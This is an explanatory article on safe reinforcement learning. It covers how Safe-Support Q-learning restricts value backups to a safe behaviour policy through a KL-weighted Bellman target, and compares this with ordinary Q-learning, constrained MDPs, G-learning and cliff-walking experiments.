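# Safe Q-learning with value backups restricted to a safe behaviour policy

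## Q-learning, behaviour policies and safe sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. Q-learning is a classic method of this kind. In its usual form, the agent tries everything, which is harmless in a board game but may do a lot of damage with a robot or a car. Some newer methods therefore collect data with a policy meant to stay among safe states, and change the Q-learning calculation so that actions the policy would rarely take carry little weight. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) describe a recent, compact version in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*.

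### States, actions and Q-values

In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state s at each time step, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

Rewards usually count for less the later they come. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 now.

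The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The optimal Q-function is that of the best possible policy. An agent that has it can act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

### One update, step by step

Q-learning starts with a table of guesses, often all zero, and corrects one entry after every step:

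Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Each update moves the entry towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Setting a value from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is called a Bellman backup.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a column of three cells and an exit at each end, where leaving by the bottom exit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, each update sets an entry equal to its target. In the first episode the agent eventually leaves from the bottom cell, so that cell's entry for "down" becomes 1. In the second episode it moves down from the middle cell to the bottom cell. The reward is 0 and the best entry in the bottom cell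 is 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An episode later the top cell's entry for "down" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as each backup passes the discounted value of the reward back by one cell.

### Learning about one policy from another's data

In the third episode of that example, the agent moves down into the bottom cell and then explores by moving back up. Q-learning still uses 0.9 as the target for the downward move, because it takes the best entry in the bottom cell whatever the agent does there. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the entry for the action the agent takes next. That action was "up", which had a value of 0 at the time, so SARSA's target would have been 0.

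SARSA learns the value of the agent's current behaviour, including its exploratory actions, so it is called on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the best policy while a different one picks the actions. The behaviour policy, written π_b, picks the actions during data collection. After training, the agent follows the learned policy, which is based on the trained Q-values.

This works because, given s and a, the reward and next state in a recorded step depend on the environment, not on who chose a or why. All assumptions about later behaviour are in the max, which the learner computes from its own table. The data can therefore come from old logs, a human operator or a hand-written controller.

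The policy that collects the data determines which Q-table entries are ever updated. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits Watkins and Dayan (1992) with the proof that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-function if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. This proof applies only when the Q-function is stored as a table. When a neural network or even a linear function replaces the table, learning from another policy's data can fail. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a seven-state example in which all true values are zero but the estimates grow without bound.

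### Why ordinary exploration has to go wrong

The standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often, including pairs that break the machine. The usual way to do this is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action that looks worse on average once in twenty steps, or about 25 times in a 500-step episode. Those steps can happen anywhere, including at the edge of a cliff. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, lists ε-greedy among the classical approaches whose random actions do not guarantee safety.

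A designer can attach a large penalty to the cliff, but the plain algorithm enters that penalty in the table only after the agent has gone over. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reduces the problem to two actions, one with an unboundedly good reward and one with an unboundedly bad reward, which the agent can tell apart only by trying them. Feedback can limit the damage. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an agent that receives a yes-or-no damage signal identifies all the unsafe actions in finite expected time, but it is still exposed to some damage, and some machines cannot be allowed even one accident.

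The knowledge of what to avoid has to come from outside trial and error. In these methods it comes from the behaviour policy, which someone builds from a trusted controller or from safe records. As a result, the data contain no bad outcomes. An untried action keeps its initial value or, with a neural network, gets an extrapolated one, and the max in the target can select that value as readily as one supported by data.

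### Three things people call safe

What counts as "safe" in CartPole, a standard test problem documented in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, depends on the researcher's definition. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees. The environment doesn't classify any smaller lean as dangerous, so Lim and colleagues chose to count any lean beyond 9 degrees as unsafe.

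A pole that leans 8.9 degrees and is falling outwards at 10 degrees a second is still within the 9-degree limit, but it will cross it at the next time step. According to the equations in Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole*, the next angle is the present angle plus the present angular speed times the length of a time step. With the 0.02-second step in OCaml's *package fehu*, the next angle is 8.9 + 0.2 = 9.1 degrees. The agent's push changes the pole's speed first and its angle only one step later, so any pole at 8.9 degrees that is falling faster than 5 degrees a second will cross the limit whatever the agent does. That is a slow fall, since with the same parameters one push in the right direction at that angle reduces the speed by roughly 14 degrees a second.

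The falling pole's state is in the safe set, S_safe, which contains the states the agent may visit. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) define it as the set of states that currently satisfy every constraint, and warn that such a state can still lead to a violation later.

A stronger property is that the agent can keep obeying the rule forever. A set of states is invariant ("control invariant" in control engineering) if from each state some action keeps the agent in the set. The largest invariant set inside S_safe excludes the falling pole. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove for deterministic systems that what they call the maximum endlessly feasible region contains exactly the states from which at least one policy obeys the constraint at every future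 step. In their car-following example, the violation takes longer to happen than it does with the pole. A car that approaches the one ahead too fast may be several steps from a collision but already unable to brake in time.

Whether a state is safe depends on the policy the agent follows. Suppose a pole is leaning 5 degrees to the right and not moving. A competent controller pushes the cart to the right, under the pole, and keeps balancing. Under a policy that pushes left at every step, the pole is past 9 degrees at the sixth step, about an eighth of a second later. The state is therefore in the controller's safe set but not in the left-pushing policy's. Hao and colleagues include a state in a policy's safe set only if the policy, starting there, remains in S_safe with probability 1. This condition is strict for a policy that acts partly at random, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance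 of leaving S_safe excludes the state.

A policy's safe set lies inside the largest invariant set, which lies inside S_safe. Yang and colleagues also note that the region where a policy is safe usually starts small and grows as training improves the policy. An agent's early policies are therefore poorly suited to collecting data safely, which is a reason to use a separate behaviour policy. The learned policy has its own safe set, so the safety of the behaviour policy is by itself little evidence that the learned policy is safe.

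### A limit on average cost, or no unsafe states

Most research on safe reinforcement learning imposes a weaker requirement than staying in S_safe. Its usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to each step alongside the reward. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected sum of discounted costs at or below a budget d. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the typical solution weights the excess cost by a multiplier and subtracts it from the objective. The multiplier is adjusted during training until the agent roughly meets the budget.

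*Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy the aggregate constraint while individual trajectories violate the rule. For example, suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 the first time the pole passes 9 degrees in an episode, and expected cost is limited to d = 0.05. Without discounting, a policy that breaks the rule in one episode out of twenty satisfies the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 400 adds only about 0.018 to the discounted cost, so even a policy that breaks the rule at that step in every episode satisfies the constraint.

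*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers stricter formulations, in which a budget must hold with probability 1 rather than on average, or a limit applies at each instant. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a hard limit on every step "state-wise". The constrained model also becomes this strict when costs are non-negative and the budget is zero, because a policy must then avoid all cost with probability 1.

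A requirement on the finished policy does not cover the agent's behaviour during training. The state-wise survey distinguishes safety during training from safety after convergence. Lim and colleagues differ from most earlier work by requiring that unsafe states never occur in the training trajectories. They object that agents trained with penalties, cost budgets or learned estimates of risk still visit unsafe states while learning.

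### Support and KL divergence

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives probability above zero, so saying that a policy never takes an action means that the action is outside its support. If π_b pushes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 in some state, both actions are in its support there. If it always pushes left, only "left" is. Lim and colleagues also apply the term to states when they assume a behaviour policy "supported on" S_safe, meaning that its trajectories remain in S_safe. With finitely many states and actions, a learned policy that starts where π_b starts and takes only actions in the support of π_b can reach only states that π_b could also have reached.

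Support gives a yes or a no. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much one policy π departs from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_b(a) )

The sum runs over the actions, and natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. If π_b pushes left nine times in ten, the numbers are:

| π: left / right | D_KL(π ‖ π_b), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.105 |
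| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 0 / 1 | 2.303 |

The divergence is small when π drops the rare action and large when π relies on it entirely. If π_b never pushes right, any π that sometimes does has an infinite divergence, because the formula divides by zero. The order of the two policies also matters, and swapping them in the third row gives 0.368.

### Safe-Support Q-learning in outline

Lim and colleagues begin with a behaviour policy π_b that acts partly at random and is assumed to stay in S_safe, though they concede that in practice it keeps a small probability of visiting unsafe states. All the data come from this policy or from a set of safe records. They change the Q-learning update only by replacing the max in the target with the best value any policy could get in the next state after subtracting a penalty for its KL divergence from π_b, weighted by λ. They mix a little uniform randomness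 into π_b to keep the divergence finite. They derive the learned policy from the Q-function only after training ends, and that policy favours actions that have high Q-values and that π_b was already likely to take.

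## Collecting data without leaving the safe set

In ordinary Q-learning, the Q-values affect which data the agent collects. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, so every update can lead it to new states, and a wrong value can lead it to an unsafe one. Safe-Support Q-learning removes this connection. In the online version that Lim and colleagues describe, the agent draws each action from a fixed behaviour policy π_b, observes the reward and the next state, computes the target and updates its Q-values. The learned policy never acts while the agent gathers data.

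The choice of backup does not affect which states the agent visits during training. With the ordinary max in place of the KL-weighted target, the agent would visit the same states with the same probabilities. Lim and colleagues made this comparison by training standard Q-learning with their behaviour policy, and neither method visited an unsafe state. The restricted backup matters later, when the learned policy acts. The smoothed behaviour policy, which gives every action some probability, is used only to calculate the target, never to choose actions in the environment.

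### What the behaviour policy must guarantee

The data are safe if every action that π_b may take in a safe state leads only to safe states. Formally, if s is in S_safe, π_b(a | s) > 0 and P(s′ | s, a) > 0, then s′ must also be in S_safe, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. By induction, an agent that starts in S_safe and follows π_b never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on rewards or Q-values.

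In CartPole, no policy can meet this condition on all of S_safe, because S_safe includes states where the pole is falling and no push can keep it within 9 degrees. The condition has to hold on a smaller invariant set that contains the starting states. Every action in the support of π_b must keep the agent inside that set; having one such action in each state is not enough. This is harder to achieve when the policy is more random.

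A behaviour policy π_b that almost never leaves the safe set still isn't safe enough for a long training run. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving the set at each step, the chance of at least one exit in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps is over 99%.

### Hand-crafted policies

Lim and colleagues build behaviour policies in two ways. The first starts from rules or a controller that already works. FrozenLake, one of their two test problems, is a 4×4 grid of ice that the agent must cross to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Their policy for it gives zero probability to any action that leads into a hole and higher probability to actions along the best paths. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, this policy satisfies the condition exactly, and anyone can check this cell by cell.

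Random dynamics can prevent even a policy this careful from reaching the goal. In FrozenLake's slippery setting, the agent is equally likely to move in its chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction. One cell of the standard map has a hole on its left and another on its right, so any move from that cell may end in a hole. An agent that must never fall has to avoid that cell, along with any cell where every action risks reaching a hole or a cell already ruled out. Working backwards through the map in this way leaves only the top row, where the agent can stay forever by pushing against the upper edge but can never reach the goal.

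Hand-written rules also become impractical when there are many states. For CartPole, Lim and colleagues started with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard engineering device that sets its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Such a controller always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and made the network's choices partly random. The network only approximates the controller, and nothing guarantees that its mistakes will be harmless.

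For problems with a few discrete actions, the method adds ε-greedy exploration restricted to safe actions. In FrozenLake, a list of forbidden moves is enough to define which actions are safe. In CartPole, whether a push is safe depends on the position and speed of the pole. With the usual parameters, if an upright, motionless pole receives four wrong pushes in a row, correct pushes can still stop it at about 5.6 degrees. After five wrong pushes, it passes 9 degrees even if every later push is correct. A safe rule would have to allow the first wrong push and forbid the fifth, which requires a model of the pole or a cautious limit on its lean and speed.

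Without such a rule, the danger is small at each step but not over a whole training run. Suppose that one push in twenty is wrong, independently of the others. The probability that five consecutive pushes are all wrong is about 1 in 3 million, so the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps is about one in seven.

### Noise in continuous actions

In the continuous version of CartPole, the action is a force between −1 and 1, and the behaviour policy needs a probability density over forces. Lim and colleagues use two forms. The mean-noise policy computes one action with a neural network and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size:

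a = clip( μ_b(s) + w, a_min, a_max ), with w drawn from N(0, σ_M² I)

Here μ_b(s) is the network's output, σ_M is the standard deviation of the noise, and "clip" moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. In the distributional policy, the network also chooses the amount of noise for each state:

z is drawn from N( μ_b(s), σ_b(s)² I ), and a = tanh(z)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. This form is more flexible because the policy can vary its actions widely when the pole is upright and stay close to the controller's actions when the pole is near its limit.

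Neither form strictly satisfies the condition, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and can produce any force in the range. Suppose the pole needs a push of 0.6 to the right. A mean-noise policy with σ_M = 0.2 pushes left whenever the noise falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 740 steps. A distributional policy centred on the same push, with σ_b = 0.1 in that state, pushes left about once in a billion steps. That probability is negligible in practice, but the leftward push is still in the policy's support.

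A policy that can take any action in any state can also produce any sequence of actions. It could meet the condition only if no sequence led out of the safe set, and then a safe behaviour policy would be unnecessary. Noise with a hard cut-off would avoid this problem if someone could work out how large the noise can safely be in each state.

Lim and colleagues call their assumption that the behaviour policy stays in S_safe "primarily conceptual" and note that meeting it may be trivial in some environments and challenging in others. For the Gaussian policies in particular, "no unsafe states during training" is best read as a very low probability of unsafe states, and that probability still has to be estimated for each system.

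### Policies fitted to safe records

The second construction starts from a dataset D_safe, which contains only transitions that avoid unsafe states. For CartPole, the dataset consists of safe trajectories that the PID controller produced. A neural network with parameters ψ then learns to predict the recorded actions, by maximising the log-likelihood

L(ψ) = Σ ln π_ψ(a | s)

over the recorded pairs of state and action. With a table in place of the network, the answer would simply be the share of visits on which each action occurred. If the records contain 100 visits to a state, with 90 pushes to the left and 10 to the right, the best-fitting probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. An action absent from the records would get exactly zero.

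A network doesn't reproduce these zeros, because the usual output layer gives every discrete action a positive probability and the Gaussian forms give every continuous action a positive density. The network also generalises between states, so an action common in one state gains some probability in similar states where it may be dangerous. One unusual action can then take the agent to a state unlike any in the records, where the fit barely constrains the network's next action.

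For this reason, Lim and colleagues do not let the fitted policy act. They use its probabilities in the target and draw every transition from D_safe. This variant is therefore offline. The agent learns only from existing records and takes no steps in the environment, so training cannot cause an accident. But someone had to operate the real system to make those records, and the accidents removed from the dataset happened during that operation.

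Removing crashes from the data can also make a risky action look safe. If a manoeuvre ends in a crash one time in ten, deleting the crashes leaves only the successes, and the learner cannot tell the manoeuvre from a harmless one. Records from a controller that reliably avoids accidents are therefore much better evidence than a reckless driver's records with the accidents removed.

### Random enough to learn from

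A reliable deterministic controller would be the safest way to collect data, but the agent would learn little from it. The controller always takes the same action in a given state, so experience never updates the Q-values of the other actions. The agent could learn how well the controller performs, but not whether other actions would do better.

The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good, however, because Q-learning is off-policy. A policy that takes the better of two actions on only one in ten visits to a state still provides 50 examples of that action in 500 visits.

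An over-cautious behaviour policy limits what the agent can reliably learn. For example, a warehouse robot's controller might always take the longer of two routes to a shelf because the shorter one passes a stairwell. If the shorter route is in fact safe, the agent cannot learn this from the data. Smoothing gives the first step of that route a positive probability in the target, but it adds no experience of what happens next. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and performance when the behaviour policy is imperfect.

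Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. If a useful state lies five unusual actions away, and π_b takes each of them one time in twenty, the agent reaches that state about once in 3 million attempts. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent begins to favour the first steps of a promising route as their values rise, so it reaches the later steps more often. Here π_b is fixed, so the route is as rare at the end of training as at the beginning.

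### Learning from a known safe policy

Trial and error alone cannot rule out every violation, so the learner needs prior information about where to begin. Like Safe-Support Q-learning, theoretical work on constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the learner is given a safe policy, but it uses this assumption to let the learner move beyond that policy.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study fixed-length episodes with a limit τ on the expected total cost of each episode. The learner doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities, but it knows one "strictly safe" policy, whose expected cost c⁰ is below τ. The gap between c⁰ and τ gives the learner room to try other policies.

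At first the learner runs only the known policy. After each episode it re-estimates the costs and adds a safety margin to each estimate. The margin shrinks as the learner visits the state and action more often, and its main part halves when the number of visits quadruples. Once the known policy's cautious cost estimate, which includes these margins, drops below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, the learner starts choosing from all policies whose cautious cost estimates are within the limit. It picks the one with the highest reward under optimistic reward estimates, which favour policies it has little data on.

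Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, every policy this learner runs has an expected cost of at most τ. The total reward it loses compared with the best policy within the limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The main term of this bound is inversely proportional to τ − c⁰, so learning is slow when the known policy only just meets the limit.

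The guarantee is weaker if the learner is given only how far below the limit a strictly safe policy stays, but not the policy itself. For this case, a second algorithm from Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. They calculate this total by adding up the amounts above or below the limit across all episodes, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

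Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to learners with several competing goals. They say it is standard, when aiming for zero violation, to assume that a strictly safe policy and its costs are known, and cite Liu and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues. They suggest that for a self-driving car, this policy could be a conservative controller with strict speed limits. If the policy is known but its costs are not, the learner can run the policy to estimate them and still avoid violations. If the learner must also find the policy, they prove only that the total violation stays below a constant.

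These guarantees limit expected cost, so they still allow visits to unsafe states. The first episode of Li and colleagues' algorithm is an example. Suppose the cost is 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at a certain step and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.1, and the known policy has an expected cost of 0.02. The algorithm runs the known policy with a probability of about 92%. Otherwise, the agent acts completely at random for the whole episode. Even if random behaviour always led to an unsafe state at that step, the expected cost would be 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.1. By their definition this is zero violation, although the agent may have up to a 10% chance of being in an unsafe state at that step.

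Setting the limit to zero would rule out such visits, but the theorems do not cover that case. They need a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero because costs cannot be negative. Safe-Support Q-learning aims to meet the stricter limit of zero. To do so, it never tries actions outside the behaviour policy, so its guarantee depends on how safe that policy is.

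### Certifying a safe set in larger systems

A designer can check the behaviour policy by hand for a small grid, but larger systems need another method. One is to divide the states into a grid and compute an invariant set directly, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables give a million grid points and ten give 10²⁰.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid by certifying only a small region around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller provably holds the system. They then train a recovery policy to bring the system back to that region. (They call it a "backup policy", which is unrelated to a Bellman backup.) A state belongs to the larger safe set if a simulation of the recovery policy from that state reaches the certified region within a fixed time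 and obeys the constraints all the way. This set is invariant because the agent can stay in it by following the recovery policy. The recovery policy itself doesn't need to be certified, because a poor one only makes the safe set smaller.

While the agent works on its main task, a final layer of the network replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe recovery available. Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. All 10,000 test episodes were safe, compared with about 59% for an agent trained with a cost budget. When they trained the task policy with the final layer and then removed it, no episode was safe. In a separate test on a simple vehicle with three state variables, the recovery method found about 98% of the largest invariant set on the slice of states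 examined.

The guarantee applies to any task policy, even an untrained one, because the method corrects each action after the policy chooses it. An agent could therefore add unbounded Gaussian noise to its actions before the correction and still stay in the safe set. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the method requires a known, deterministic model of the system, a certified region to return to, and a starting state from which the recovery policy works. On a real machine, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

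## The Bellman backup weighted by the behaviour policy

Data collected by the safe behaviour policy can't correct the Q-value of an action that the policy never tries. If that value is the highest in a state, the max in the ordinary target selects it. Lim and colleagues change the target for this reason.

Whether this happens depends on the rewards and the starting values. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its Q-table starts at zero, and its behaviour policy never steps off a nearby cliff. Every action the robot tries ends up with a negative value, while the step off the cliff stays at zero and so has the highest value in every cell along the edge. The max therefore values those cells at 0, even where the goal is ten steps away and the true value is −10. A policy that takes the highest-valued action would walk off the cliff. In FrozenLake the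 same starting value does no harm, because the only reward is 1 at the goal and the true value of falling into a hole is 0. With a neural network it is harder to predict which untried actions will get high values, since each update for one action also shifts the values of others.

Ordinary Q-learning tends to correct such errors. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) explain in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that an agent visits a state more often when it overestimates the state's value, and the extra visits make the estimate more accurate. An agent that always follows π_b never makes those extra visits, so the error remains and spreads to earlier states. If a state has a false value of 2, rewards are zero and γ is 0.9, the target for a step into that state is 1.8, and the target one step earlier is 1.62.

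### Three ways to value the next state

Every target in Q-learning is the reward plus γ times an estimate of the next state's value, so the repair only has to change how the agent calculates that estimate. For example, the next state might have three actions, L, R and U. The behaviour policy takes L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3, and never takes U. The Q-values are 0.5 for L, 0.9 for R and 2 for U, where the 2 is an extrapolation error. The reward for reaching the state is 0 and γ is 0.9.

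With the maximum over all actions, the state's value is 2 and the target is 1.8. This target depends entirely on the value of an action that the agent has never tried.

The average under the behaviour policy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, which gives a target of 0.558. This is the target of Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA that averages over the actions the agent might take next instead of using the value of the one it takes. U has a weight of zero, so its value doesn't affect the target. But the agent learns only the return it would get by following π_b forever. Although its table shows that R is better than L, it values the state as if it would keep choosing L 70% of the time.

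Lim and colleagues take a position between these two. They let the agent shift probability towards R but charge it for departing from π_b. The value of the next state is the best result any policy π can get there after paying the charge:

V(s′) = max over π of [ Σ π(a) Q(s′, a) − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_b) ]

A policy that gives U any probability at all has an infinite KL divergence from π_b, so U drops out. (Lim and colleagues put the smoothed behaviour policy into this formula, which gives U a small weight again. The calculations in this section use π_b itself.)

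### Solving for the best trade-off

The formula seems to require a search over every possible policy at every update, but the search has an exact answer. Start by defining

Z = Σ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

and a policy p that multiplies each probability in π_b by exp(Q(a)/λ), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(a) = π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the Q-value of any action in the support of π_b:

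Q(a) = λ ln Z + λ ln( p(a) / π_b(a) )

Now substitute this for Q(a) in the quantity to be maximised. The average of λ ln Z under π is just λ ln Z, because it doesn't depend on the action. The two remaining terms both contain ln π_b(a), which cancels, and what is left is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_b) = λ ln Z − λ D_KL(π ‖ p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when π = p, and its largest value is λ ln Z. This gives the KL-weighted backup:

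target = r + γ λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp( Q(s′, a)/λ )

Lim and colleagues derive the same formula using Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus method for maximising a quantity under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. As in ordinary Q-learning, the target is r if s′ ends the episode.

In the example with λ = 0.1, exp(0.5/0.1) is about 148 and exp(0.9/0.1) is about 8,103. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, they contribute 104 and 2,431, so Z is 2,535. Its logarithm is 7.838, which multiplied by 0.1 gives a value of 0.784. The best policy p takes R about 96% of the time. Its average Q-value is 0.884, and its divergence from π_b is almost 1 nat, so the penalty is about 0.1. With λ = 1, the penalty per nat is ten times as large. The best policy then raises the probability of R only from 0.3 to 0.39, and the value is 0.638.

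| How the next state is valued | Value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all actions | 2 | 1.8 |
| Average under π_b | 0.62 | 0.558 |
| KL-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.705 |
| KL-weighted, λ = 1 | 0.638 | 0.574 |

The last three rows would be the same if the Q-value of U were 2 million.

### What λ does

As λ grows, the KL-weighted value λ ln Z approaches Q̄, the average Q-value under π_b. When λ is large, every Q(a)/λ is small, so exp(Q(a)/λ) ≈ 1 + Q(a)/λ and Z ≈ 1 + Q̄/λ. Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x for small x, λ ln Z ≈ Q̄. The next term in the expansion is the variance of the Q-values under π_b divided by 2λ. In the example, Q̄ is 0.62 and the variance is 0.0336, so for λ = 1 the approximation is 0.62 + 0.017 = 0.637, close to the exact value of 0.638.

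As λ shrinks, the value tends to M, the highest Q-value among the actions that π_b supports, which is 0.9 in the example. If π_b gives the action with this Q-value probability b, then Z includes the term b exp(M/λ) and can't exceed exp(M/λ), so the KL-weighted value lies between M − λ ln(1/b) and M. The lower limit is 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78 for λ = 0.1 and 0.888 for λ = 0.01, and it approaches M as λ approaches zero.

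The lower limit also helps interpret the backup. If the agent always takes an action that π_b takes with probability b, it incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/b). The penalty is zero for an action that π_b always takes, 1.2λ for one with probability 0.3, and 6.9λ for one with probability 0.001. It grows without bound as the probability falls to zero, but slowly, so a large enough error in the Q-value of a rare action can still outweigh it.

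These penalties add up, so the choice of backup matters more over several steps than in a single state. Suppose that in each of three successive states, π_b takes a usual action with probability 0.7, which ends the episode with no reward, and an unusual action with probability 0.3, which leads onward. The third unusual action gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. The ordinary maximum values the first state at 1. The average values it at 0.3³, or 0.027, which is the probability that π_b completes the route. The KL-weighted backup with λ = 0.1 subtracts about 0.12 for each unusual action, which gives 0.64. With λ = 1 it gives 0.045, only slightly more than the average. If λ is too high, the agent can therefore still find slightly better actions in individual states, but it puts almost no value on a better plan that needs several unusual actions.

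Whether a value of λ is high depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving λ. Only the differences between the actions' Q-values matter, because adding a constant to all the Q-values adds the same constant to λ ln Z. In a problem such as CartPole, where a good controller can make up for one wrong push, those differences may be small even when the Q-values are large.

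### The same update under another name

The formula is about a decade older than its use in Safe-Support Q-learning. Fox and colleagues called it G-learning and wrote it with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Their target is

c − (γ/β) ln Σ ρ(a′) exp( −β G(s′, a′) )

where c is the cost of the step, G is the table of expected costs, and ρ is a "prior policy" chosen before learning starts. Replacing c with −r, G with −Q, ρ with π_b and β with 1/λ, and then reversing the sign of the whole expression, turns it into the KL-weighted target. The limits match too. At β = 0 the target is the average under the prior policy, and as β goes to infinity G-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning, provided the prior gives every action some probability.

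Fox and colleagues wanted to reduce an error that the max causes even for actions the agent has tried many times, not to meet a safety requirement. When Q-values are noisy, the highest estimate is likely to be one that chance has pushed up, so on average it is higher than the true maximum. Sutton and Barto call this error maximisation bias and give a small example in their textbook. From a first state, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a second state, where the available actions give random rewards with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Right is the better move, but after a few tries at least one action in the second state usually appears to be worth more than 0. Averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning strongly favoured the left move at first, and throughout the 300 episodes it moved left more often than random exploration required.

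G-learning starts with a small β because early estimates are noisy and an average is safer than a maximum, then increases β in proportion to the number of updates. Fox and colleagues compared it with Q-learning and several other methods in an 8×8 grid with random slides, over 250,000 updates and averaged over 100 runs. The cost per step was fixed in one version of the grid and random in the other two. In both versions with random costs, G-learning beat all the other methods on bias, absolute error and the quality of the resulting policy. Simply averaging under a uniform prior always did better than Q-learning at first and worse later. The comparison favours G-learning a little, because Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast β grows.

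This evidence shows that the KL-weighted backup can reduce overestimation caused by noise. It is less informative about untried actions, because the agent in these grids received its states and actions at random and so tried everything. The prior was always uniform, although Fox and colleagues suggest putting knowledge into it, for example by giving a lower probability to moves into a wall. They also warn that an incorrect prior can slow learning. Lim and colleagues take the idea of an informed prior further by using a safe behaviour policy as both the prior and the source of all the data. They also hold λ fixed, so their agent does not gradually return to ordinary Q-learning the way G-learning does as β grows.

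### Walking along a cliff

The G-learning experiment that comes closest to a test of safety is cliff walking, a standard test in reinforcement learning. In the version in Sutton and Barto's section *Q-learning*, the agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step has a reward of −1, except that a step off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs right along the cliff.

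With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of this shortest path and follows it, but a random action occasionally takes the agent over the cliff. With four possible moves, the chance of a random step down is 2.5% in each cell, so an agent that passes ten cells of cliff falls on roughly one attempt in five. SARSA's values account for its random actions, so it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, SARSA earned more reward than Q-learning, although Q-learning found the better policy for an agent that never acts at random. A section of another textbook, *On-Policy Learning*, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the optimal route may be dangerous while the robot is still exploring.

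Fox and colleagues ran a similar test with a milder cliff. A step cost 1, a fall cost 5, and the agent returned to the start after a fall or on reaching the goal. They compared Q-learning, Expected SARSA and G-learning, all with ε = 0.1, for 250,000 steps. Q-learning again walked along the edge. Expected SARSA soon learned to avoid the cliff, as its use of averages would suggest. G-learning avoided the cliff even more than Expected SARSA did, although it is an off-policy method and doesn't include the agent's exploration in its values.

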